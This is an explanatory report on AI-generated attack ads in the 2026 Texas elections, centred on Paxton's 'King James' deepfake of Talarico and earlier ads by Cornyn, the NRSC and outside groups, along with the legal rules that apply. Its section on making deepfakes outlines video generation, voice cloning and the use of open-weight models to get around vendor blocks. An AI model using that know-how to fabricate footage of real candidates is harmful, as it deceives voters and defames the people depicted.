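# AI-Generated Attack Ads in the 2026 Texas Elections: The Paxton and Patrick Ads and the Rules That Apply

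## The candidates, the two races and what a deepfake is

In September 2026, two Republican campaigns in Texas released attack ads that used AI-generated video of their Democratic opponents. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and a candidate for the U.S. Senate, released an ad showing his opponent, James Talarico, reading an invented Bible. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor running for re-election, released ads showing Democrats at football games. None of these scenes took place. Such footage is usually called a deepfake, which means realistic AI-generated video, images or audio of a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

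### The candidates and their offices

Paxton had been attorney general since 2015. The attorney general is the state's top lawyer and represents Texas mostly in civil cases. The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached Paxton in 2023, and the Texas Senate acquitted him of all charges. In 2026 he challenged John Cornyn, a four-term U.S. senator, in the Republican primary. Neither man won a majority on March 3, so they met again in a runoff on May 26, a week after President Donald Trump endorsed Paxton. Paxton won the runoff with 885,949 votes, about 64 percent, to Cornyn's 501,725, according to KSAT's *ELECTION RESULTS* (2026). Cornyn was the first sitting senator from Texas to lose renomination since 1970.

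Talarico, a state representative from the Austin area, won the Democratic nomination in March with 52.4 percent of the vote against U.S. Representative Jasmine Crockett. He was 37, a former teacher and a student at a Presbyterian seminary. He often quotes Scripture, and *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) counts his ability to present faith as a Democratic strength among the main reasons for his success. Religion was a large part of how he introduced himself to voters, which may be why Paxton's campaign made Scripture the subject of its ad.

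Patrick, the lieutenant governor, had also held his office since 2015 and was seeking a fourth term. The lieutenant governor presides over the Texas Senate and largely controls which bills move through it. Mahajan noted in *Live Texas election results* (2026) that many people describe the office as the most powerful in the state's government. Most of that power comes from the Senate's own rules, which let the lieutenant governor appoint committee members and decide what reaches the floor for a vote. Any Texas bill on deepfakes in campaign ads has to pass through the Senate, where Patrick presided.

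His Democratic opponent was Vikki Goodwin, a state representative since 2019. She beat the union representative Marcos Vélez in the May primary runoff with about 68 percent of the vote. Gina Hinojosa, another state representative, was the Democratic nominee for governor against the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott.

### The state of the races in September

Paxton was probably slightly behind entering the fall, in a state that Trump had carried by nearly 14 points two years earlier. The University of Texas and its Texas Politics Project surveyed 1,200 registered voters between August 5 and 13 and found Talarico ahead 42 percent to 39, with 14 percent undecided. Emerson College polled 1,000 likely voters on August 9 and 10 and found Paxton ahead 47 to 46. Univision and YouGov interviewed 1,000 registered voters between August 27 and September 4 and found Talarico ahead 48 to 43.

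The margin of error in that last poll was 3.6 points on each candidate's share. The margin on the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as large, so chance alone could have produced even a five-point lead. The polls were more informative together, because none from late August to mid-September had Paxton ahead, though some had the race tied or within a point.

Mahajan reported figures from the ad research firm AdImpact showing that advertising in the race had passed $500 million by election day. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) called the two campaigns the most expensive Senate campaigns in the country. Talarico's campaign had spent $136.4 million by October 14, and Paxton's had spent $17.5 million. Paxton relied on super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to a candidate. AdImpact's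 October data showed about $239 million in spending in his favor, compared with roughly $45 million from the major groups on the Democratic side. One Republican super PAC, Texas PAC, accounted for nearly $149 million of the advertising.

Some rules depend on who pays for an ad. A candidate's own campaign pays for a candidate ad, while a party committee, super PAC or nonprofit pays for an outside-group ad. The ad with the invented Bible was a candidate ad, paid for from the smaller of the two budgets on Paxton's side. Generated footage costs little to produce, which would suit a campaign with less money, although television time costs the same whatever the ad contains.

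In the race for lieutenant governor, Patrick, the Republican, had spent $39.8 million by October 24, while Goodwin had spent about $2.3 million. For much of the year he campaigned mostly against Talarico, who was running for a different office, and he did not name Goodwin in his ads until late August. Serrano (2026), in *Vikki Goodwin ousts longtime Texas Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick*, described the contest as unexpectedly close in its final weeks and noted that Patrick had not named his opponent or run attack ads in this way in earlier elections. A Siena University poll of 614 likely voters from September 8 to 11 showed Goodwin ahead by one point, but a Texas Southern University poll of 1,800 likely voters a week later showed Patrick ahead by six.

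### The results on November 3

The Democrats won all three races.

| Office | Democrat | Republican | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. Senate | Talarico, 5,447,080 (55.1%) | Paxton, 4,250,704 (43.0%) | 12.1 points |
| Lieutenant governor | Goodwin, 5,085,428 (51.7%) | Patrick, 4,486,096 (45.6%) | 6.1 points |
| Governor | Hinojosa, 5,232,690 (52.8%) | Abbott, 4,525,990 (45.7%) | 7.1 points |

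The Associated Press called the Senate race for Talarico on election night. He was the first Democrat to win a statewide election in Texas since 1994 (Elliott, *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race, AP Calls*, 2026) and the first to win a Senate seat there since 1988. Patrick conceded to Goodwin late the same evening (Vasquez, *Vikki Goodwin defeats Dan Patrick in Texas lieutenant governor race*, 2026). Abbott conceded to Hinojosa (Vasquez, *Texas election results*, 2026).

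The results do not show whether the AI ads worked or failed. Both of the men who ran them lost, but Democrats took every statewide office on the Texas ballot, so something much larger than any single ad affected the results. Patrick lost by a slightly smaller margin than Abbott and by about half of Paxton's margin. The final polling averages had Talarico ahead by around three points, and he won by twelve, but the vote totals do not show whether a particular ad contributed to that difference.

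### How a campaign makes a deepfake

To show an opponent saying something they never said, a campaign needs a likeness, a voice and a script. The likeness is easy to find because politicians appear in hours of public video and thousands of public photographs. A staff member gives a video generator one or more of these pictures and a written description of the scene, such as the candidate waving a sheet of paper at a lectern in a crowded hall.

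The generator is a model trained on a very large collection of video. Most such models use a method called diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to real clips, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the model starts with random noise and removes it over many small steps. The photograph and the written description guide each step, producing a video of that face in that scene.

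Cloning a voice requires a sample of the person's speech, and with current tools less than a minute can be enough. Software converts the sample into numbers that capture features such as pitch, timbre and accent. A speech model can then generate speech in that voice from any text, and another model adjusts the mouth in each video frame to match the sounds. Some newer generators produce the picture and sound together.

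The script needs no new technology. A staff member writes it, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and its wording determines most of what viewers believe about the person on screen. The rest is ordinary editing. Generated clips tend to be short, and some have visible faults, such as hands that change shape or nonsensical lettering, so an editor makes many versions, keeps the best and joins them. The editor can also add a disclosure label, an on-screen or spoken notice that the ad contains AI-generated or altered material.

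A second method starts from a real recording and replaces only the voice and mouth movements. This can be harder to detect because the rest of the picture is genuine. Some companies block requests for video of public figures, but this is a weak barrier because a campaign can use another service or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

### How a deepfake differs from an edit or a cartoon

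Campaigns misrepresented their opponents on film long before deepfakes existed. Suppose a candidate says, "My opponent claims that I want to close rural hospitals, and it is a lie." An editor who keeps only the words "I want to close rural hospitals" has made a misleading ad without any AI. But the candidate did speak those words, and a reporter can find the full recording and show what the editor cut. A deepfake has no original recording of the event it shows. The person in the ad can only deny that the event took place, which is harder to prove than that an editor cut a quote.

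A cartoon is also an invention, and often a crueler one, but viewers can see that it is a drawing and do not take it as a record of real events. The same is true of a crude caricature made by an AI model. The caricature is AI-generated video, which means any footage that a generative model made wholly or largely, whether or not anyone means it to deceive, but it is not a deepfake because it does not look real.

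Some cases are harder to classify. If a synthetic candidate reads aloud a message that the real candidate once posted online, the video is still a deepfake in the sense used here, because the person never spoke the words on camera, but it misleads less than an invented quotation does. A deepfake can also put a convincing face in a scene that hardly anyone would believe. Campaigns that make such footage can turn to the parody defense, the argument that an ad is so plainly a joke that no reasonable viewer would take it as real. How well that argument works depends on the viewer and on whether the joke is still obvious in a ten-second clip on a phone.

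Texas law has a narrower term of its own, "deep fake video." It covers only video, and it requires an intent to deceive.

### Why it matters that one race was federal

Both contests were on the same Texas ballot, but they were legally different kinds of election. Paxton and Talarico were in a federal race, meaning one for Congress or the presidency. Patrick and Goodwin were in a state race, and Abbott and Hinojosa were in another.

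The two races differ most visibly in their campaign finance rules. Senate candidates report their finances to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, and candidates for lieutenant governor report to the Texas Ethics Commission. In the 2025–26 cycle, federal law allowed one person to give a Senate candidate no more than $3,500 per election. Texas sets no such limit for lieutenant governor. A wealthy donor could therefore give a large sum directly to Patrick's campaign, but had to give most of it to an outside group to support Paxton.

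For deepfakes, the more important difference is who may make the rules. The Texas Legislature can regulate ads in state races, within the limits of the First Amendment, which protects political speech in both state and federal elections. In federal races, the Federal Election Campaign Act, the main federal campaign finance law, also limits what the Legislature can do. Under a clause in the Act, its provisions override, or preempt, state law "with respect to election to Federal office."

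Read literally, the clause would override almost any state law that touches a Senate campaign. Under the FEC's narrower interpretation, set out in its regulation, federal law displaces state rules on political committee registration, financial reporting, and contribution and spending limits, but states can still punish offenses such as voting fraud and ballot theft. A deepfake ban does not clearly belong to either group. A state can argue that the ban protects voters from fraud, and a campaign can answer that it regulates the content of a federal candidate's advertising, which is a matter for Congress. Federal law is arguably more likely to preempt a required disclosure label than a ban, because it already prescribes the notices that federal campaign ads must carry.

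So a Texas statute might apply to Patrick's ads but not to a similar ad from Paxton. The FEC has no general authority over ads about state candidates, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the stations that carry ads for both state and federal races. A campaign can also involve both levels of government. Patrick was a candidate for state office who spent much of 2026 attacking a candidate for federal office.

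## Earlier AI ads in the Senate race, January to August 2026

Texans had seen AI-generated attack ads in the Senate race for eight months before Paxton's campaign released its ad with the invented Bible. Republicans made most of them, first against each other and then against Talarico. In the January ads, AI-generated versions of politicians danced or posed, while the accusations came from real clips or a narrator. From March on, some of these versions also spoke and sang, so the politicians seemed to condemn themselves.

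### The primaries, January and February

Paxton's campaign released its first AI ad of the year on January 16. To persuade Republican voters that Cornyn was too close to Democrats, the 39-second ad showed him dancing with Crockett, who was then running in the Democratic primary. According to the Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn*, the pair two-step in cowboy boots in a honky-tonk, swing dance in the Senate and waltz in front of the Capitol among swaying lawmakers. Between the dances, the ad played real footage of the two complimenting each other. The dancing also alluded to a 2024 interview in which Cornyn said that it is hard to pass bills without a "dance partner" and that he had offered to be Crockett's.

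A line of tiny white text in the final seconds disclosed that AI had generated some of the video and called it "satire that does not represent real events." The Dallas Observer found the label easy to miss but doubted that anyone could take the ad for real. The Texas Tribune, which reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads from the primary candidates, also thought it looked like animation, with stiff movements and faceless people in the background. But Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that people who scroll quickly often mistake parody for the real thing.

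When CBS Texas asked Cornyn about the ad in late January, he called it "absolutely silly" and said that viewers who see an AI fake must think "the whole thing's phony, including the message." His campaign released its own AI ad the same day, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported in *John Cornyn’s Campaign Uses Very Tactic He Called ‘Phony’ The Same Day*. The 30-second digital ad targeted Wesley Hunt, a Texas congressman and the third main candidate in the Republican primary. A synthetic Hunt appears in a series of scenes with a Pomeranian, a show dog rather than a working one, while a narrator questions his conservatism and repeats "that dog won't hunt."

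Cornyn's ad had no label. It was more polished than Paxton's, so the Tribune had to look for small faults, such as an oddly folded flag, and use detection tools, which put the probability that it was AI-generated at 99 percent. Hunt joked that Cornyn should use more AI because it made him look younger.

Democrats used the technology too. In December 2025, Crockett posted a video in which she appears as a baby and accuses a baby Donald Trump of rigging Texas elections. It came from Diaper Diplomacy, a YouTube channel that depicts public figures as small children. Viewers are unlikely to have mistaken it for real footage, and on YouTube it carried the platform's notice for altered or synthetic content.

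Crockett's ad of February 8 is harder to defend. It ends with an image of her in front of a large crowd, which Google's chatbot Gemini identified as made with Google's AI. Google's image generators add an invisible watermark that Gemini can check for, so this is better evidence than a guess based on blurred faces. Her campaign answered critics by praising the "hundreds of hours of real craft" behind the ad and did not say whether it had used AI. Although the image attacked nobody, it gave voters false evidence of her popularity, and a rally crowd is much more believable than a senator waltzing.

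Cornyn's campaign also posted plain cartoons, including ones of Talarico as a vampire named "Taxula" and former congressmen Beto O'Rourke as "Franken-Beto" and Colin Allred as a green-skinned witch.

AI ads also appeared further down the ballot. Kat Wall, a Republican challenging state Representative Angelia Orr in the primary, published a YouTube video that used cloned voices and synthetic versions of Orr, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to present Orr as a friend of foreign adversaries. Orr's clothes and the setting closely resembled those in a newspaper interview she had given four years earlier, which was probably the source of the likeness. The narrator said at the very end that the ad was a parody made with AI video tools. A spokesperson told the Tribune that the campaign used AI only to make points it could document.

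### The Republican committee's ad of March 11

Eight days after Talarico won his primary, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign arm for Senate races, released a digital ad against him. The ad shows an AI-generated Talarico looking into the camera and reading aloud posts that the real Talarico had written years before.

The committee had already tried this method on a smaller scale. In October 2025, it made a video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying aloud a quotation he had given to a news outlet, as Campaigns & Elections' *‘A Parody Tool’* noted at the time. The Talarico ad was much longer, at 85 seconds. CNN reporter Dale wrote in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that none of the committee's earlier ads had shown a fake candidate talking so realistically for so long.

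A narrator introduces the ad as "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets." The transcript the NRSC published with the ad contains five passages from his posts, four from 2021 and the last from 2013. The AI-generated Talarico comments on each.

| What Talarico had posted | What the synthetic Talarico adds |
| --- | --- |
| "Radicalized white men" are the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat | "Oh I remember this one" and "So true, so true" |
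| His office was the first in the Texas Capitol's history to put pronouns on its business cards | "Oh I love this one too!" |
| He answered Christians who used scripture to justify bullying trans children that "in my faith, God is non-binary" | "Oh this one is touching" |
| As a white man he was open to the same radicalization, but he had learned equality and inclusion when young | "Should have been a preacher" |
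| He had been the only teenage boy at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004 | "Oh and best for last!" |

Talarico wrote everything in the left-hand column, but Dale found no evidence that he ever said any of the remarks in the right-hand column. A 2021 post is evidence of what Talarico thought that year, but showing him reading it aloud in 2026 and murmuring "so true" makes him appear to still agree with all of it and to be pleased with himself. The committee also had to choose a tone of voice for the written posts, and it made him sound proud.

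The order of the posts also matters. The fourth passage seems to continue the first, since "the same radicalization" must refer back to something. Together, they are partly a confession, in which Talarico counts himself among the men at risk. The ad puts two unrelated posts between them and follows the confession with the joke about the preacher, while a second voice repeats the words "white men" and "white boy."

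The ad had a disclosure label, which Dale timed. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in small text in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start. They then shrink and fade but stay on screen for more than a minute while the synthetic Talarico talks, and the larger version returns for the last five seconds. The label was therefore visible for almost the whole ad, far more disclosure than Paxton's dance video or Cornyn's ad about Hunt had.

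Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the label did not come close to proper disclosure. He told Dale that the average person scrolling through X or YouTube would not notice it, and that he had missed it himself on first viewing. He judged the face and voice "very good," apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture, and did not think most people would immediately know that the video was fake. He also said that even if the posts are real, watching the candidate read them "lands differently" and can reasonably count as deceptive. A larger label would not fully address that objection.

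Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, saw the label as a sign of changing norms. Campaigns seemed to her to be moving from hiding synthetic video to using it openly, provided they tell viewers what they are watching. Her account fits the committee's intention better than it fits the label itself, which was faint text in the corner. A campaign that wanted every viewer to know the video was synthetic could have had the narrator say so, as Wall's did.

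The committee defended the ad by saying the words were Talarico's. A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that it had only used a modern tool to visualize real statements, "within all legal and ethical parameters," but had no comment on the remarks the committee seemed to have made up. The communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, said Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words." Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, made a similar argument in an interview that The Dallas Express quoted. He thought the ad was lawful because its makers "are not falsifying what he said." This is a good defense of the five posts, but it does not cover the six added remarks, which are in the committee's own transcript.

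Talarico's campaign did not dispute the posts. Its spokesman, JT Ennis, said that the Republican candidates were scared of Talarico and called the videos an attempt "to mislead Texans." This kind of ad is harder to rebut than one with invented quotations, because Talarico's campaign would have had to concede that most of the script was accurate before explaining why a few words between the quotations mattered. Paxton's campaign used the same method in September. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), his ad also had a synthetic Talarico deliver real remarks, though with some of the wording altered.

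### The Republican runoff, March to May

Paxton and Cornyn still faced a runoff and continued to use AI against each other. On March 17, Cornyn's campaign released a music video based on "Love Shack," the 1989 hit by the B-52s. Townhall (2026) reproduced the announcement post by Cornyn adviser Matt Mackowiak. The video shows a man who resembles Paxton in a car with two women. Black squares reading "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2" cover the women's faces. The singer describes him heading down "the corrupt highway" in an Uber.

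The scenes were invented, but the accusation drew on public records. Fox 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad* reported that records at Paxton's 2023 impeachment trial showed that an Austin developer had created an Uber account under the name "Dave P." Paxton used the account to travel to the developer's home and to the apartment of a woman with whom he was allegedly having an affair. His wife later accused him of adultery in her divorce petition.

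Cornyn's campaign called the video a parody. Caldwell (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns*, described the Paxton figure as an animated likeness, which would put the ad closer to a caricature than to the Talarico video released six days earlier. The loudest complaint was about the song and came from the B-52s, who said they had formally demanded that the campaign stop using their music in a "tasteless and illegal way." The campaign declined to say whether it had replied or to discuss its use of AI.

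In April, Paxton's campaign ran an ad showing an AI-generated Cornyn sitting on a beach and going down a water slide. The narrator said that Trump's agenda was on hold "because John Cornyn is on spring break" and proposed giving him a permanent vacation. Cornyn had left Washington for the Senate recess, but a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*AG Paxton says it’s time for Cornyn’s ‘permanent vacation’ in new ad*) that he was traveling around Texas, with events in five cities that week. The water slide was an obvious joke, but it made it easier to accept the ad's factual claim that Cornyn had gone on holiday while Congress had work to do.

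### Outside groups against Talarico, June to August

After Paxton won the runoff on May 26, outside groups took over much of the AI advertising against Talarico. In June a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content in several days. The best known runs for 15 seconds and shows Talarico in a dress like the one Julie Andrews wore in *The Sound of Music*, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. One of the favorite things is "changing the gender of all your offspring." The Advocate noted that the ad never displays a disclaimer.

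Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, checked the ads for the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. She found that some rested on real remarks with the context removed and that others misstated his views:

- In the song, Talarico appears to favor changing the gender of children. He had said in an interview on June 8 that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.
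- Another ad shows him as a disheveled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary," a phrase from the same 2021 post that the Republican committee had used.
- In a third he sweeps the ground at a border fence and rolls out a welcome mat, to cheers from tattooed men with guns. Talarico had said that the border should have a welcome mat and "a lock on the door," and the ad left out the lock.
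- A fourth has two women discussing a new language called "Talarico," a joke about his use of "neighbors with a uterus" in place of "women."

In March, the committee quoted whole sentences from Talarico's posts and invented his attitude. Citizens for Sanity started with a phrase or a position and invented nearly everything else, including lyrics that contradicted what Talarico had said days before. But a man singing show tunes in a white dress is less likely to pass for real campaign footage than a man in a blazer reading his own posts.

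Reach is easier to establish for these ads than for the earlier ones. Tuquero found in Meta's public ad library that they had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, and one person can see an ad many times, so the number of people reached was smaller, perhaps much smaller. The ads also ran on X, and Tuquero reported that the song had millions of views online. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that the group spent six figures on that campaign. News coverage also brought the ads an audience that the group did not pay to reach. Dale had observed in March that the NRSC saw little downside to deepfakes because even outraged viewers and reporters draw attention to the message.

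On June 9, Governor Greg Abbott also shared a picture of what looked like a female version of Talarico. Tuquero checked it with Gemini, and the result indicated that Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of it.

In early August, the American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group that supported Paxton, released the last notable ad before September. It imitated the "Daisy" ad that Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran in 1964, in which a small girl counts flower petals until a countdown begins and a nuclear bomb explodes. In the new version, the girl picks petals in a field and then lies in a hospital bed wearing an oxygen mask. A doctor tells her to "keep counting," and the camera shows that he is an AI-generated Talarico. A narrator says that "the trans industry preys on confused children."

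The left-leaning site Raw Story collected hostile reactions to the ad in *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026). One journalist wrote that using an AI version of a candidate in an ad should lead to jail. Max Flugrath, a Democratic strategist, said, "They're so desperate to make James Talarico seem extreme they need AI." These reactions came from opponents and are weak evidence of how undecided Texans saw the ad. The ad's content is a more serious matter, since it shows Talarico about to operate on a child, two months after he had publicly opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors, and has none of the comedy of the June song. In any earlier election, an ad could have carried the same message with an actor in a surgical mask, but viewers would have seen an actor instead of Talarico's likeness.

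### Cost, speed and the change since 2024

Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Tuquero that making a scene like this used to require "a full movie studio." Few candidates would have gone to the trouble. The Republican firm FP1 Strategies said the ad about Hunt and the Pomeranian took one day and credited it to its creative director, Trent Wisecup, according to *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026). The ad won four Reed Awards, prizes for political advertising.

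Some months earlier, Wisecup had told Campaigns & Elections about a mock game show that FP1 made for a super PAC in South Carolina. AI produced the studio, the audience and the contestants. The firm hired no actors, built no set and avoided a weeklong shoot, and the client paid only the production fee. FP1 has an interest in advertising its speed, and Wisecup gave no dollar amounts. But other Republicans also said in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials. The six ads from Citizens for Sanity show how many different scenes a group can now release within days.

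Wisecup called AI a "parody tool" and said it works if the maker is funny and "transparent about it." The Hunt ad was funny but had no label, so it was not transparent.

A survey for the American Association of Political Consultants found that most consultants used AI to speed up research and routine tasks. Vinny Minchillo, a Republican ad maker, told Shamy that he had used it for a transition between two shots or to make a still picture move, "in very small ways that you don't notice." Axios reported that 64 percent of Republican consultants in a March survey by the association used AI daily at work, compared with 49 percent of Democrats.

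The gap in advertising is much wider than the gap in daily use. By September 4, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads nationwide that were generated or enhanced with AI, backed by just under $80 million in spending. The count includes any ad with confirmed AI material, from deepfakes to synthetic backgrounds. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads, and Democratic ones sponsored 11 percent. Sixty-nine percent of the ads had no AI disclaimer, so the unlabeled ads in Texas were typical.

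Democrats in other states did make AI ads. In *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, a conversation between Glueck and her *New York Times* colleague Tiffany Hsu, Hsu mentioned a Democrat in upstate New York whose ad used AI-generated video to mock the Republican congresswoman Elise Stefanik. In Illinois, Jesse Jackson Jr. ran an endorsement from the former congressman Bobby Rush, who had asked the producers to use AI to restore his cancer-damaged voice. Governor Gavin Newsom of California posted an AI-generated video of Trump and his officials crying in handcuffs. In Maryland, Harry Dunn's ad used AI-generated men in suits to represent the cryptocurrency industry and the pro-Israel lobby, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

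But the National Democratic Training Committee, which trains Democratic candidates, advises them in its AI course not to make fake videos of opponents. The group's founder said that more than 1,000 people had taken the course. Talarico's campaign promoted its own restraint with AI, and by October one of its ads carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

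Two years earlier, both parties had mostly avoided AI ads. Shuham cited the Wesleyan Media Project's estimate that campaigns spent about $50,000 on them in the 2024 elections and more than $137 million in the 2026 cycle by late October. Part of the increase may come from better counting, since *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) described the project's tracking of AI ads as new. But an increase this large is still mostly real. Better and cheaper generators explain some of it, though campaigns could already make crude deepfakes in 2024. A Center for Democracy & Technology study published in November 2025 found that campaigns had held back because they feared how the press and the public would react.

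Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the center, told Tuquero that the Trump administration had since made the practice seem normal by using AI imagery in its everyday communication. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, gave the same explanation for a deepfake he released in November 2025. In it, Senator Jon Ossoff says he has only seen a farm on Instagram, which Ossoff never said. Collins replied to the criticism that his team was "doing it just like the White House."

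Another reason, Kreps told Dale, is that once one campaign uses a tactic, its rivals adopt it to avoid falling behind. The order of events in Texas fits this pattern. Cornyn's campaign released its first AI video of a rival within two weeks of Paxton's, on the same day that Cornyn called such ads phony. In April, some operatives still advised against deepfakes. They told Axios that most voters could now tell real footage from fake, and that a campaign that tried to mislead them risked a backlash and might seem dishonest.

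## Paxton's ad showing Talarico reading an invented Bible

In September, Paxton's campaign released "King James", an ad that shows an AI-generated Talarico reading aloud from a Bible whose text the campaign had made up. Nearly every line is based on something the real Talarico said about God, Jesus, sex or the country. But he said those things on at least six occasions over almost five years, and the campaign reworded most of them and joined them into a speech he never gave.

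### The script

The ad opens like the Book of Genesis. "In the beginning, God was nonbinary," the synthetic Talarico reads, "and he wasn't a Christian." God then creates six genders by saying, "Let there be six genders." The synthetic Talarico also reads a version of John 3:16, the verse in which God gives the world his only son. In this version, the son is "a radical feminist" who "never asked people to worship Him."

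The biblical language then stops. "Look," the synthetic Talarico says, "I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity." A narrator calls Talarico "wrong for Texas." The synthetic Talarico then says, "America is not a Christian nation," and the narrator adds that he is wrong for America too. This follows the transcript in Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), an article from a conservative outlet that liked the ad. Paxton then appears on screen and says he approved the message, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026).

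The title is a pun on Talarico's first name and the King James Version, the 1611 English Bible whose phrasing the opening imitates. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in a joint article with Religion News Service that Paxton encouraged Texas students in 2025 to recite the King James version of the Lord's Prayer. The article also reported that two-thirds of Texas adults identify as Christian, so much of the audience could be expected to know the verses and notice that "six genders" replaces "light."

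The change from scripture to ordinary speech probably affects how viewers take the words. Almost anyone who knows Genesis would recognize the line "Let there be six genders" as parody. But a sentence that starts with "Look, I always think of myself" sounds like a candidate in an interview, and nothing in the wording marks it as part of the joke. Axios called the ad realistic. A viewer who understood that the Bible was invented could still believe that the last two lines came from real footage of Talarico. He did say both, but in other places and, in one case, five years earlier.

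### Release, length and label

The San Antonio Current reported that the campaign released the ad to coincide with the Republican Midterm Convention in Dallas. The ad was probably out by September 8, when *Paxton Points to Talarico's Own Claims about God, Jesus in New Attack* (Giatti, 2026) described a new ad, paid for by Paxton's campaign, that accused Talarico of weaponizing the Christian faith for political purposes. This is very likely the same ad, although the headline quotes "God is not a Christian," which is Talarico's wording, not the script's. Patrick's first football ad had appeared over the Labor Day weekend (ending September 7), so the two campaigns released their deepfakes within a few days of each other.

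Republicans at the convention would have known the ad's line of attack. Criticism of Talarico's remarks about religion had become a regular part of Paxton's stump speech by mid-August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At a July rally in McAllen, Paxton began listing his differences with Talarico, starting with family, then interrupted himself to talk about faith first and spent the next minute on it. On Patrick's podcast, he called Talarico's views "antithetical to historical Christian views." The ad turned this part of the speech into a video and gave the lines to Talarico.

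The campaign's target voters are less obvious. A Fox News poll that The Texas Tribune cited found that 78 percent of white evangelicals already supported Paxton, compared with 57 percent of people who regularly attend worship. That left a good number of churchgoers whom he might still win over, or at least discourage from voting for Talarico, a seminarian.

Blaze Media's transcription is 75 words long. Reading it aloud with Paxton's approval statement would take about 30 seconds, the usual length of a television commercial.

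The campaign posted the ad on X, and it was also on YouTube. Whether it ran on television is unclear. Paxton's spoken approval suggests that the campaign at least had television in mind, because federal law requires a candidate to give one in television ads but not in ads that appear only online. A week after the release, FactCheck.org described Paxton as "running" the ad, which could mean online or on television. But in late August The Texas Tribune reported that he had spent very little on advertising in the general election, while Talarico had spent nearly $29 million. The pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. planned to spend at least $10 million in Texas, half of it supporting Paxton and half attacking Talarico, according to a filing reviewed by Reuters and cited by The Advocate.

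The Advocate, the San Antonio Current and Blaze Media all described the ad without mentioning a disclosure label. The Advocate's article was a detailed complaint about deception, so its writer would probably have mentioned a large label. The writer could have missed a small one, since the labels on earlier ads in the race had been easy to miss. So "King James" probably had no label that a casual viewer would notice, and it may have had none at all.

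### Where each line came from

The table below pairs each of the synthetic Talarico's lines with the closest words that the real Talarico is known to have used.

| In the ad | What Talarico said | Occasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | "God is nonbinary" | Speech on the Texas House floor, 2021 |
| God "wasn't a Christian" | "God is not a Christian" | Sermon in Austin, October 22, 2023 |
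| "Let there be six genders" | "many more than two biological sexes — in fact, there are six" | Texas House committee debate, April 2021 |
| Jesus "was a radical feminist" | Jesus was a "radical feminist" | Sermon on abortion, 2022 |
| Jesus "never asked people to worship Him" | "Not once in the entire Bible does Jesus ask us to worship Him" | Original occasion unclear; on social media by early June 2026 |
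| "I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity" | The same words | *Activist Theology* podcast, March 2021 |
| "America is not a Christian nation" | The same words | *Vote Common Good* podcast, January 13, 2026 |

The line about hating Christianity is probably the most damaging in the ad and also one of the most accurate. The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, published the podcast audio of it in June, and the research arm of the Republican National Committee spread it. Emmons's *James Talarico says he 'hates Christianity' in interview with 'transqueer' theologian* quotes Talarico leading into the sentence with "Yeah. And that's, you know." Paxton's campaign replaced this with "Look," which makes him sound surer of himself, but left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did James Talarico say he is “a Christian who hates Christianity”?* (2026)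 rated the quotation true and added that people who share it often leave out the context. The ad quotes Talarico more accurately than Paxton's earlier stump speech did, in which Paxton had him saying "I'm a Christian, but I hate Christianity."

Talarico made the remark while talking with two progressive theologians about politics and the faults of institutions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he told them he kept returning to Christianity because he found nothing in any political philosophy or economic theory "as truly radical or revolutionary as the teachings of that barefoot Rabbi." Without that explanation, the remark sounds like an admission that his faith is an act, but in context it is a complaint about the religion by someone devoted to its founder. His spokesman, JT Ennis, said in June that a seminarian who had dedicated his life to Jesus's teachings "obviously doesn't hate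 Christianity." Still, the rest of the interview would not have reassured every voter, since Talarico also called Jesus a socialist and praised his longtime minister as a "true white traitor."

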